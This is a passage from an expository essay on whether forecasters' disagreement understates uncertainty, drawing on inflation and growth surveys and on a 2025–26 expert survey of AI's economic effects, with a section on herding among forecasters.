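The last row covers ten years, each as calm as the first. A ten-year forecast is exposed to the common shocks of all ten years. If each shock permanently changes the growth rate, their variances add up to 0.9, ten times the one-year figure. Disagreement then understates uncertainty by almost half.

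That result depends on the shocks lasting. If half of each shock's effect on the growth rate wore off every year, the accumulated variance would never exceed 0.12, and a forecast for the tenth year would be only slightly more exposed to shocks than one for next year. Growth usually recovers after a recession, but a change in what technology can do may affect growth permanently.

### American inflation

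*Disagreement as a Measure of Uncertainty* (Bomberger, 1996) found that forecasters in the Livingston survey, a long-running poll of American economists, made larger errors in predicting inflation after they had disagreed more. Disagreement also predicted the size of the errors better than ARCH, the standard statistical method, which predicts large errors after earlier large errors.

Two years later, Rich and Butler (1998), in a comment also called *Disagreement as a Measure of Uncertainty*, objected that consecutive Livingston surveys forecast some of the same months. A single surprise can therefore affect two forecast errors in a row, and Bomberger's estimation method was not valid for such errors. Using a method that allows for the overlap, they found that disagreement added nothing significant once they accounted for ARCH effects. Bomberger's result is therefore weaker support than it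 looks, though forecast errors are a good yardstick.

In *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, Giordani and Söderlind (2000) calculated the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty in the SPF. They used the first-quarter surveys from 1969 to 1999, in which panelists gave probabilities for that year's inflation. (A correlation of 1 means two series move exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Disagreement had a correlation of 0.46 with the typical panelist's stated uncertainty and 0.85 with the uncertainty in the *pooled* forecast, which the Philadelphia Fed makes by averaging everyone's probabilities.

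The higher figure is less impressive than it seems. The variance of a pooled forecast is, by arithmetic, the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual central forecasts:

$$\text{pooled variance} = \text{average individual variance} + D$$

Disagreement is thus one of the two components of the measure it is supposed to predict, so the 0.46 correlation is the fairer test. It means that disagreement accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the uncertainty panelists reported. Giordani and Söderlind nevertheless concluded, in a revised version that extends the data to 2001, that disagreement was a better proxy than earlier work had suggested. Other economists have criticised their method of calculating individual uncertainty, which fits a bell curve to each panelist's probabilities. This is hard to justify when a panelist has used only one or two of the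 ranges on the form.

The pooled formula looks like Lahiri and Sheng's, but its terms are different. In theirs, a forecaster's uncertainty includes the individual part of the error, and so already includes disagreement. Pooling adds disagreement to that uncertainty, which counts it twice if forecasters have allowed for their own mistakes. Giordani and Söderlind themselves noted that the pooled forecast is hard to justify as a forecast unless individuals underestimate their uncertainty.

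One study tested three measures of uncertainty about inflation. For each measure, it drew a band around each year's average forecast that should have contained actual inflation 90% of the time if the measure was accurate. Bands based on the pooled forecast contained actual inflation in 90% of the years, compared with 81% for bands based on the typical panelist's own uncertainty and 55% for bands based on disagreement alone. Over three decades that included two oil shocks, a reader who took disagreement for uncertainty would have been surprised in almost half the years instead of one in ten.

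### Britain and the euro area

The Bank of England has asked outside forecasters for probabilities since 1996. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Prediction*, analysed 39 of these surveys, up to November 2005, each with between 23 and 38 respondents, mainly City of London firms, universities and consultancies. For forecasts nine quarters ahead, disagreement had almost no correlation with average stated uncertainty (0.03 for inflation and −0.11 for GDP growth).

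For inflation at shorter horizons, they first found high correlations, 0.63 for the current year and 0.86 for the next. But these came almost entirely from the first three years. In May 1997 the new government gave the Bank control of interest rates, and over the next two years forecasters became more certain about inflation and agreed more. From the second quarter of 1999 onwards, the correlations were 0.02 and −0.08.

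Britain then had an unusually quiet decade, with inflation between 1.9% and 3.2% and growth between 0.7% and just under 4%. Boero, Smith and Wallis later extended the data to include the financial crisis and, as Rich and Tracy report, found a strong positive correlation. A few surveys again drove most of it, this time at the start of the crisis. Boero, Smith and Wallis concluded that disagreement is useful when it moves a lot and that its small quarterly movements mean little.

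Rich and Tracy's study compared individual forecasters, using one-year-ahead forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2017. For each forecaster in each survey, they calculated the average distance between that person's point forecast and everyone else's. They then tested whether people whose forecasts were further from the others were also less certain, measuring uncertainty by the interquartile range of each person's probability distribution.

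For GDP growth, forecasters whose predictions were one percentage point further from the others' gave ranges only about 0.11 points wider. The relationship was statistically significant but too weak to matter in practice, since distance explained only 0.6% of the variation in uncertainty. It was no longer statistically significant after Rich and Tracy controlled for differences between forecasters and survey dates. A second measure of distance, which compared whole sets of probabilities instead of single numbers, explained 7% of the variation, or about 1% with the same controls.

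### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Data | Yardstick for uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomberger | Livingston survey, US inflation | Size of later errors | Disagreement predicted it |
| Rich and Butler | Livingston survey, US inflation | Size of later errors | Nothing significant beyond ARCH |
| Giordani and Söderlind | SPF, US inflation, 1969–1999 | Panelists' stated uncertainty | Correlation of 0.46 |
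| Boero and colleagues | Bank of England survey, nine quarters ahead, 1998–2005 | Respondents' stated uncertainty | Correlation of 0.03 for inflation, −0.11 for growth |
| Rich and Tracy | European Central Bank survey, 1999–2017 | Each person's stated uncertainty | Distance from others explains under 1% |

Part of the difference between the American and British results comes from the history of inflation in each country. American inflation was low in the 1960s, very high in the 1970s and low again in the 1990s, and both disagreement and stated uncertainty rose and fell with it. Two series that both make large movements in the same direction will be correlated. In Britain after 1999 there was hardly any shared movement, and the remaining variation was mostly noise.

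The British link appeared only when something large was happening, whereas Lahiri and Sheng expected disagreement to work best in stable times. When they tested their formula on the SPF, they found the link only in periods of low volatility, according to Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*. Both findings can be true because the formula requires common shocks to be of *constant* size, which can hold even while other things change. If $\sigma_\lambda^2$ is constant and forecasters' individual errors grow, disagreement will track uncertainty closely. If everything is constant, there is no change in uncertainty to track. If a crisis makes both terms jump together, disagreement will look like a good proxy even though it misses most of the jump.

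Rich and Tracy looked for such a change by comparing 1999–2007 with 2010–2017, when forecasters were more uncertain. They found the link between disagreement and uncertainty about equally weak in both periods. The comparison is a weak test of the formula because it leaves out 2008 and 2009, the two most eventful years.

Their study also answers a different question. Lahiri and Sheng's formula relates to years: is uncertainty higher when the panel disagrees more? Rich and Tracy asked about people: is the odd one out less certain than the rest? The answer could easily be no to the second and yes to the first. In fact Giordani and Söderlind found this combination in the American data. Across years, disagreement and stated uncertainty had a correlation of 0.46, but within a year the correlation between a panelist's uncertainty and distance from the median averaged 0.02. The European result therefore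 shows that outliers are not especially doubtful people. It says less about whether a planner should worry more in a year when forecasters are far apart. (A separate study of the same survey, by Abel, Rich, Song and Tracy in 2016, did look at the panel as a whole and found no meaningful link there either.)

The remaining explanation is that stated uncertainty is a poor measure of actual uncertainty. In Rich and Tracy's data, who the forecaster is explains 48% of the variation in stated uncertainty about GDP growth, and the date of the survey explains only 8%. For disagreement, the forecaster explains 6% and the date 44%. A forecaster whose ranges were among the widest quarter in one survey had a 75% chance of being in that quarter again in the next. Forecasters tend to keep giving wide or narrow ranges whatever the economy is doing. During the financial crisis, disagreement rose sharply,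 while stated uncertainty rose much less and then stayed high for years.

The ranges people give also depend on the answer options on the survey form. Li and Tay (2021), in *The Role of Macroeconomic and Policy Uncertainty in Density Forecast Dispersion*, noticed that SPF panelists' ranges for inflation became narrower from the first quarter of 2014, when the Philadelphia Fed replaced options running from 0% to 8% with options running from 0% to 4%. The forecasters probably didn't become more certain about inflation in that same quarter.

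Li and Tay therefore also compared disagreement with an index by the economists Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng that measures how predictable the American economy is at each date. Using SPF data from 1992 to 2016, they found that disagreement was higher when the economy was less predictable, especially in forecasts for more distant dates. Disagreement had no such link with the panelists' stated uncertainty, which was itself only weakly related to the index. These results are some evidence that rising disagreement can warn of rising uncertainty. They don't show that disagreement captures the level of uncertainty, because a measure can rise at the right times and still be far too low.

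Common shocks are important. Rich and Tracy (2017) found that most of the variation in forecasters' accuracy came from the date of the survey, with some years hard for nearly everybody to forecast.

### When disagreement is larger than uncertainty

The formula makes disagreement the smaller quantity, but there are cases in which it is the larger one.

The simplest involves the average forecast. Individual errors partly cancel when someone averages the forecasts, and common shocks don't. The variance of the average forecast's error is

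$$\sigma_\lambda^2 + \frac{D}{N}$$

With 36 forecasters in the calm year above, the variance of the average forecast's error is 0.09 plus 0.007, for a standard deviation of 0.31. A planner who relies on the average forecast in quiet times therefore faces less uncertainty than the forecasters' disagreement of 0.5 suggests. In the volatile year the standard deviation is 2.0, and averaging hardly reduces it.

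This cancelling depends on the individual errors being unrelated, so it may not happen if forecasters hold rival models. Suppose nine people forecast 2% and a tenth, using a model that the other nine reject, forecasts 12%. The standard deviation is 3.2 points, all of it due to one person. The tenth forecast may be a useful warning or a mistake, but publishing it did not make growth harder to predict. A reader with good reason to reject the tenth forecaster's model can ignore most of the disagreement, but for a reader who cannot judge between the models, both are possible and the disagreement is real uncertainty. Patton and Timmermann's 2010 work on the SPF suggests that such rival views are common even in ordinary forecasting. They traced most of the persistent differences to different starting beliefs about the economy, and few to different information.

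Disagreement can also exceed *stated* uncertainty because forecasters are too sure of themselves, like the five in the first section whose narrow ranges did not overlap. Lahiri and Sheng's formula provides a check for this. Forecasters who allow for both common shocks and their own possible mistakes should, on average, state more uncertainty than the group's disagreement. If a group's disagreement is larger than its average stated uncertainty, its members have left something out. The American inflation forecasters passed this check, but not by much. Between 1969 and 1999, their disagreement averaged about two thirds of their typical stated uncertainty, with both measured as variances. Passing doesn't prove that stated ranges are wide enough, because a group can allow for its own disagreements and still ignore common shocks, which a later section discusses.

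### What this means for forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth meet both conditions under which disagreement should understate uncertainty. Most of them look ten years ahead or more, and they depend on how fast AI improves and spreads, which nobody controls or can predict well. If AI improves faster than every economist assumed, all of their estimates will be too low. This has already begun to happen to the estimates of 2023 and 2024. A shortage of electricity or a strict new law could instead make every estimate too high. Such shocks may also last, because AI does not usually lose an ability it has acquired.

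Five of the ten-year estimates from the previous section apply mainly to the United States: Acemoglu's 0.1 points a year, Penn Wharton's 0.15, the OECD team's 2025 range with a midpoint of 0.85, Aghion and Bunel's 1.0 and Goldman's 1.5. Their standard deviation is about 0.6 points, which is a variance of 0.35. A common shock would add to this uncertainty. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and put growth one point higher in it. An event with a 14% chance of adding one point has a variance of 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.12. By this rough calculation, adding the two variances gives a total standard deviation of about 0.7 points, only slightly more than the disagreement alone.

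If rapid AI progress would instead add ten points, still less than Korinek and Suh's model gives after full automation, the variance is 12 and total uncertainty is 3.5 points, about six times the disagreement. The calculation is crude because it mixes ten-year estimates with survey answers about the late 2040s and treats the scenario as all or nothing. Even so, it shows that how badly disagreement understates uncertainty depends most on how strongly growth would respond to very capable AI, which is one of the main things economists disagree about. The next section gives the measured shares.

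The formula applies only to forecasts of the same quantity by people who believe them, and the range from 0.07 to 30 meets neither condition. Including the two take-off models makes disagreement enormous, possibly much larger than the uncertainty a reasonable person should have. So the argument that disagreement understates uncertainty applies only to the narrower group of genuine forecasts.

The common shocks might also turn out to be small. Firms took decades to reorganise around electricity, and if they are as slow with AI, what the best models can do in 2030 may have little effect on GDP by 2035. A hard ceiling on the share of work that machines can take over would also limit the effect. Most AI estimates concern AI's contribution to growth, so they are hardly affected by the wars, recessions and changes in the birth rate that move GDP away from every forecast of total growth.

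Forecasters who share inputs disagree less but are just as likely to be wrong. When several economists take the share of work exposed to AI from the same study, a mistake in that study moves all their estimates together. The mistake becomes part of the common shock, the error that all the forecasts share, so disagreement among them doesn't reflect it.

The hardest problem is measuring the missing term, the likely size of common shocks. For inflation or GDP growth, economists can estimate it from decades of past errors, and Lahiri and Sheng recommend models that do this by tracking recent volatility. No such record exists for AI's contribution to growth, because nobody can observe it. The tests above also used forecasts for no more than about two years ahead, so they don't show whether the formula holds at a ten-year horizon. The formula gives good reason to think that disagreement among genuine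 forecasts of AI's effect understates the uncertainty, but it doesn't show by how much.

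## How unsure are economists about their own AI forecasts?

Most published estimates of AI's economic effects don't include probabilities, but the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave them, so their individual uncertainty can be compared with their disagreement on the same question. For US growth up to 2030, an individual economist's uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for the disagreement between economists. The survey has also led to debate over whether economists disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy.

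### Who answered

The researchers ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (3%) finished it. After checking credentials, they kept 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 people who work on AI policy. They usually combine the company and policy people as "AI experts". Response rates were higher in the other groups, where 38 of 54 superforecasters and 401 of 1,395 members of the public finished.

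The survey took eight hours on average, which probably explains part of the low response rate. Experts earned $100 an hour, and the researchers promised $500 prizes to the ten who explained their forecasts best.

The researchers invited economists who publish on AI, economic growth or technological change. They also invited well-known figures, including every living winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, but only two of the well-known economists are in the final sample. The others in the sample are younger, less cited and more likely to be European than those invited. About a quarter have more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those invited.

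To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. The heaviest weight is 13 times the lightest, and one person's answers account for about 6% of the total weight. The weighting left the economists' median forecast for overall growth at 2.5%, but it lowered their forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, a drop that depends on a small number of people.

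### Three levels of AI by 2030

Respondents read descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take up to five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

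The descriptions cover what AI *can* do as cheaply and reliably as a professional, but not how many firms use it. Respondents were free to assume that regulation or habit would delay adoption.

Each respondent then estimated the chance that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Their estimates for the slow scenario varied widely. A quarter of them gave it less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Estimates for the rapid scenario varied less, with the middle half between 6.7% and 20%.

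### What economists predicted

For GDP growth, respondents gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, once for their overall view and once assuming rapid progress. For the slow and moderate scenarios they gave only a 50th percentile. Economists' answers for the five years to the start of 2030 were:

| | Average odds | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Median 10th percentile | Median 90th percentile |
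|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Slow progress | 38.6% | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.2 | | |
| Moderate progress | 47.4% | 2.6 | 2.2 to 3.0 | | |
| Rapid progress | 14.0% | 3.3 | 2.9 to 4.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

*Growth is in percent a year.*

An overall forecast should be an average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their odds, and here it nearly is:

$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.47$$

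The match is only a rough check, because medians of different people's answers don't have to add up in this way. But it does suggest most economists reached 2.5% with the scenarios in mind. For the late 2040s, the same calculation gives 2.6%, compared with the economists' overall median of 2.5%.

The calculation also shows how little the odds matter. By late 2026 AI had already gone past parts of the slow scenario, since it was finding new solutions to difficult research problems. Suppose economists now ruled that scenario out and split its 38.6% between the other two in proportion. The average would rise only to about 2.8%. (A later panel did give the rapid scenario higher odds, with much the same growth forecasts.)

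The most common reason economists gave for expecting so little extra growth from much better AI was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to noticeably raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of power and chips. The researchers suspect that respondents stayed too close to the past growth rates the survey form showed.

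The timing also lowers the 2030 forecasts. The growth forecast covers the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. A forecaster who expects rapid progress to arrive late in the decade should expect most of its effect after the forecast period. The forecasts for the late 2040s therefore better show what economists think rapid progress would do. For that period, the median forecast under the rapid scenario is 3.5%, with a 10th percentile of 1.0% and a 90th of 7.0%.

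### Splitting the variance

The table suggests that economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts is larger than the disagreement among them. The middle half of economists' overall forecasts spans one percentage point, while the middle half of a typical economist's own distribution, with percentiles of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0, spans about 1.6 points.

Karger and colleagues measured this more precisely by fitting a bell curve to each respondent's percentiles. They then combined the curves as if drawing a growth rate in steps: pick an AI scenario according to its odds, pick an economist, and draw from that economist's curve for that scenario. The growth rates from these draws have a standard deviation of 1.49 points, or a variance of 2.23. (For the headline medians they combined the percentiles differently.)

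The law of total variance divides that figure into parts. If $Y$ is the growth rate and $X$ is whichever scenario or forecaster is picked,

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{average of } \text{Var}(Y \mid X) + \text{variance of } E(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the variation that remains once $X$ is known. The second is the variation in the central forecast from one $X$ to another. Applying the law to scenarios and then to forecasters gives four parts, shown here as shares of the variance of growth up to 2030:

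| Source of variance | Each economist's own doubt | Differences between economists |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI will progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| How fast GDP will grow, given that progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |

The right-hand column adds up to about 16% and the left-hand column to about 84%. Sixteen percent of the variance of 2.23 is 0.37, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The remaining 1.87 gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The two standard deviations add up to more than 1.5 because only variances can be added.

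A reader who judged the economists' uncertainty by their disagreement would therefore conclude that growth is predictable to within about 0.6 points, but a typical panel member is more than twice as unsure. Measured as variances, the panel's disagreement is only a fifth of its stated uncertainty, so it easily passes the check based on Lahiri and Sheng's formula.

Most of this doubt has little to do with the pace of AI progress, because the forecasts are for total growth. If economists knew that AI progress would be slow or moderate, the standard deviation would fall only from 1.49 to 1.36. If they knew that progress would be rapid, the standard deviation would rise to 1.98, because they are less sure what would happen then. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not by themselves make growth much easier for these economists to predict.

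### Where economists disagree more

Differences between economists matter more for some quantities than for GDP growth, and they usually matter more at the longer horizon. They matter most for the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one (62.6% in January 2025).

| Forecast by economists | Total standard deviation | From own doubt | From differences between economists | Differences as a share of variance |
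|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth to 2030 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 16% |
| GDP growth, late 2040s | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 40% |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 25% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2050 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 19% |

*Standard deviations are in percentage points.*

The median economist expects labor force participation to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55.0% if AI progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, a quarter of economists expect 50% or less and a quarter expect 60% or more. Those with low forecasts think AI will push or tempt much of the population out of work, while those with high forecasts think new jobs will absorb most of these people.

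Economists who forecast faster growth also tended to expect fewer people to work. Sixteen of them forecast growth of at least 5% a year up to 2030 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under that scenario was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the rest. So a minority of the panel has a consistent picture of a transformed economy, in which output rises quickly and far fewer people work. The median growth forecast of 3.5% reflects the majority's view and doesn't show that this minority exists.

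Participation in 2050 is also where the AI experts look overconfident. Differences between them account for 62% of the variance, so their disagreement is larger than their average stated uncertainty. This means they have left out some uncertainty, because an expert who allowed for the chance that colleagues are right would state a wider range. Among superforecasters, the share is 26%.

### Is the argument about AI or about economics?

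Cunningham, who compiled the table of fourteen published forecasts, argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's effect on growth mostly agree about economics. He thought that forecasters differed mainly over how quickly AI would become more capable. He put less weight on differences over AI's effect so far, the speed of adoption, and how well AI can substitute for human services.

In the survey, however, differences over how fast AI will progress account for 0.3% of the variance in growth up to 2030, while differences over growth at a given rate of progress account for 16.1%. For the late 2040s, the figures are 0.3% and 19.4%.

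The 0.3% looks suspiciously small for a panel whose members gave the slow scenario anything from under 17% to over 60%. A short calculation explains it. If rapid progress adds $\Delta$ points to growth, an economist who gives it a probability $p$ expects $p\Delta$ points of extra growth on average. Differences in $p$ therefore create a variance of

$$\Delta^2 \times \text{Var}(p)$$

The middle half of economists put $p$ between 6.7% and 20%. If their answers followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 10 percentage points, or 0.1. The typical economist's answers imply growth of about 2.4% without rapid progress and 3.3% with it, so $\Delta$ is about 0.9. The variance from differences in $p$ is then 0.81 × 0.01, or about 0.008, which is 0.4% of the total of 2.23.

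Differences over $p$ account for a tiny share of the variance because economists think rapid progress would add less than a point to growth by 2030. Differences over $p$ would create as much variance as differences over effects only if this added growth, $\Delta$, were about six points. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation adds 16 points, so a ten-percentage-point difference in the probability of full automation changes expected growth by 1.6 points, more than the standard deviation in the survey.

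The two findings are compatible. If people agree that very capable AI would transform the economy, their forecasts depend mostly on whether they expect it to arrive. Economists in this survey disagree about whether it will, and the median economist expects a modest effect.

The method could have produced a result that supported Cunningham, as Karger and colleagues show with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, and the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Differences over AI progress account for 11% of the variance, and differences over growth given progress account for 3%. The real economists' forecasts produced the opposite result because their forecasts for the different scenarios are much closer together.

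A second result supports the survey's interpretation that the dispute is not mostly about AI progress. If it were, economists who think rapid progress likely should forecast much faster growth than those who think it unlikely. Those who gave rapid progress above-median odds forecast 2.6% growth up to 2030, and the rest forecast 2.2%. The two groups also forecast similar growth if rapid progress happens: 3.3% among those who think it more likely and 3.5% among the rest.

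### How much the caveats change

Some of the 16.1% may be disagreement about AI that the method counts as disagreement about economics.

One reason is that the calculation has only two scenarios. The researchers asked for a full range only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to work out a combined slow-or-moderate scenario by subtraction. But economists disagreed most about whether AI progress would be slow or moderate, and combining those scenarios counts that disagreement as one about growth. The effect is small because the median forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation from the spread of the odds suggests that this disagreement accounts for about 2% of the total variance.

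The vagueness of the scenarios is a bigger problem. Each scenario combines research, programming, creative work and robotics, and respondents had to choose the best overall match, so two people could choose "rapid" while imagining quite different AI systems. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. Suppose two economists share the same theory of how AI affects growth, but one expects AI to barely pass the threshold for rapid progress and the other expects it to go far beyond. The first might forecast 4% growth in the rapid scenario and the second 10%. The method would count this gap as disagreement about economics, even though they disagree only about AI.

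Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents departed from the scenario descriptions but think this has little effect. In their written explanations, these respondents mostly departed in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robots. This is decent evidence that misunderstandings don't account for much of the variance. It is also a reason to distrust the median forecast of 3.3% or 3.5%, because if many economists assumed weaker robots, they were forecasting the effects of a less capable AI than the one in the scenario.

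The sources of the 16.1% limit how large the error could be. About 5.6 points come from differences within the rapid scenario and 10.5 from differences within the combined slow-or-moderate one. The reading most favourable to Cunningham would attribute to AI all of the 5.6 points, plus another 2 from the disagreement over slow and moderate progress. With the original 0.3 added, AI would account for about 8% of the variance and economics for a little under 9%, which is roughly equal. These caveats would allow a larger share for AI only if economists also read the slow and moderate descriptions very differently.

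The researchers also dropped between 11% and 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, because the respondent's overall range was too narrow to contain the rapid scenario at the odds the respondent gave it. For an economist with the median percentiles from the first table, the subtraction gives a sensible result at 14% odds of rapid progress, with growth of 2.4% without rapid progress and a standard deviation of 1.0. At 40% odds, the rapid scenario alone would add more variation than the overall range allows, so the subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible.

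The test therefore tends to remove people who give rapid progress high odds but a narrow overall range. The pace of AI should matter most for these people, so removing them probably lowers the 0.3% a little. People may also fail the test because they answered carelessly or because the bell curve is a bad fit.

The researchers cut the distributions off at 10% growth to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. But in the rapid scenario for the late 2040s, a quarter of economists gave a 90th percentile of 10% or higher, and a quarter of AI experts gave about 16% or higher. The cap therefore makes the panel look more certain and more united than it was. It probably doesn't bias the result against Cunningham, because an economist who expects 20% growth from rapid AI progress disagrees with colleagues mainly about its effects.

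Finally, when respondents were asked for their odds, they saw that an earlier panel had expected about 30% of experts to choose slow progress, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. Economists didn't just copy these numbers, since they gave rapid progress only 14%, but seeing them may have pulled their odds closer together and reduced the measured disagreement about AI.

### Were Cunningham's people in the survey?

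Cunningham was explaining why published forecasts differ, and those are much further apart than the survey's. Half of the surveyed economists were within one percentage point of one another on overall growth. Because they mostly agreed on 2% to 3%, the survey can't show much about why some published forecasts reach 30%.

Karger and colleagues say that their survey sample may have missed the people with the most extreme beliefs about AI progress, and it does seem to lack those at the high end. They sent about 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies, and 30 people completed the survey. Three quarters of the AI experts, a group that also includes the policy specialists, gave rapid progress a probability of 20% or less. The median AI expert expected unemployment of 4.8% in 2030, or 7% with rapid progress, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that it could reach 10% to 20%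 within five years.

Even so, the forecasts of the AI experts who did answer support the survey's conclusion more than Cunningham's. Disagreement over AI's effects accounts for 31% of the variance in their forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, compared with 0.4% for disagreement over its progress. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of their forecasts range from 3.1% to 10% growth a year.

Cunningham's explanation fits the widest gap among the published estimates better than it fits the others. Acemoglu and the builders of the take-off models use similar economic reasoning, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, but make very different assumptions about what AI can do. The estimates between 0.1 and 1.5 points differ partly over how much time AI saves, which is a question about AI, but also over how much of the work it can do profitably, which is largely a question of prices and adoption.

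Economists who forecast 3.5% growth for the rapid scenario may also not have pictured it fully. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people do. He now thinks that this might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas". Respondents who had eight hours to fill in a long form could likewise have made forecasts about very capable AI without taking it literally.

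A more flattering explanation for the 3.5% is that AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at *most* tasks, and people still set the overall direction. Korinek and Suh's 18% requires machines that can do *every* task. An economist could accept their model completely and still forecast modest growth for the scenario as written, especially if adoption is slow. Asking the same panel about a fourth scenario, in which machines can do every task, would show which explanation is right.

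## Do forecasters follow one another or share the same inputs?

The economists in the Karger survey mostly forecast growth of 2% to 3%. Karger and colleagues found even closer agreement among nine government and private forecasts of US growth from 2025 to 2029, eight of which were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Forecasters could end up this close together by working separately from the same evidence, or by *herding*, which means shifting a forecast toward other people's and away from one's own evidence. Some may instead be *anti-herding*, which means exaggerating how far they differ from the crowd.

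Herding makes forecasts disagree less than the forecasters themselves do, and anti-herding makes them disagree more. Shared inputs don't hide differences of opinion, but they expose every forecaster to the same mistakes. The shared inputs behind the AI estimates are easy to trace, but there is no good evidence yet of herding or anti-herding.

### Reasons to join the crowd or leave it

Being wrong alone hurts a forecaster's reputation more than being wrong along with everyone else. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled a similar effect among company managers. Managers who worry about their standing in the job market sometimes ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments, which is rational for them but wasteful for society. Scharfstein and Stein thought this result depended on able managers having more similar information than less able ones,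 so that agreeing with others is a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment with the same title, showed that the model produces herding without this assumption in all but degenerate cases.

Publicity pulls forecasters the other way. In the model of Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and for favourable press coverage. The coverage goes to whoever predicts the outcome exactly, and several winners have to split it. All the forecasters have the same information and know the true probability of every outcome. Someone who forecasts $x$ expects to earn

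$$w - s(\mu - x)^2 + bP\,\frac{f(x)}{n(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a fixed amount, $\mu$ is the average outcome, $f(x)$ is the probability of $x$, $n(x)$ is the number of people forecasting it, and $P$ is the value of the publicity. The weights $s$ and $b$ measure how much the employer cares about accuracy and publicity, respectively.

Forecasters who care only about accuracy all forecast $\mu$, while those who care only about publicity keep moving to the forecast with the highest $f(x)/n(x)$ until the ratio is the same everywhere. Suppose 100 forecasters care only about publicity, and growth has a 60% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%. Sixty of them will forecast 2%, and twenty will choose each of the others. Each of the sixty has a 60% chance of winning a sixtieth of the publicity, and everyone else has a 20% chance of winning a twentieth, so each forecaster expects a hundredth.

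These forecasters all hold the same beliefs, yet the spread of their forecasts matches the true uncertainty exactly. If employers reward accuracy as well, the forecasts bunch closer to the average and their spread understates the uncertainty. So even in the model that gives forecasters the most reason to stand apart, the spread measures uncertainty correctly only when employers don't reward accuracy.

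Laster and colleagues tested the model on twenty years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that holds an annual dinner in honour of its most accurate forecaster. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to the *consensus*, the average of all the forecasts, while independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest. Straying tended to reduce accuracy, since the consensus was more accurate than virtually every individual. The pattern fits the model, but it doesn't prove that publicity is the cause, because people with unusual views may be more likely to set up on their own.

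### A test with one half as the neutral score

Forecasts can cluster even when forecasters aren't herding, so a test for herding needs more than the distance between forecasts. In *Who herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati devised a test for financial analysts that compares their forecasts with what later happened.

Suppose the consensus is 2% growth and Clara's own evidence points to 3%, with possible outcomes following a bell curve around 3% and a standard deviation of one point. If she honestly publishes 3%, her forecast will be too high 50% of the time. If she herds toward the consensus and publishes 2.5%, it will be too high 31% of the time. If she exaggerates her difference from the consensus and publishes 3.5%, it will be too high 69% of the time.

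The test does the same for forecasts below the consensus and averages the two results:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{too high} \mid \text{above consensus}) + P(\text{too low} \mid \text{below consensus})\Big]$$

A score of one half is neutral, a lower score indicates herding, and a higher score indicates anti-herding. The score averages the rate at which forecasts above the consensus are too high and the rate at which those below it are too low, which protects the test against common shocks. An unexpected boom, for example, lowers the first rate and raises the second, and the two changes offset each other. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts who forecast company earnings anti-herd.

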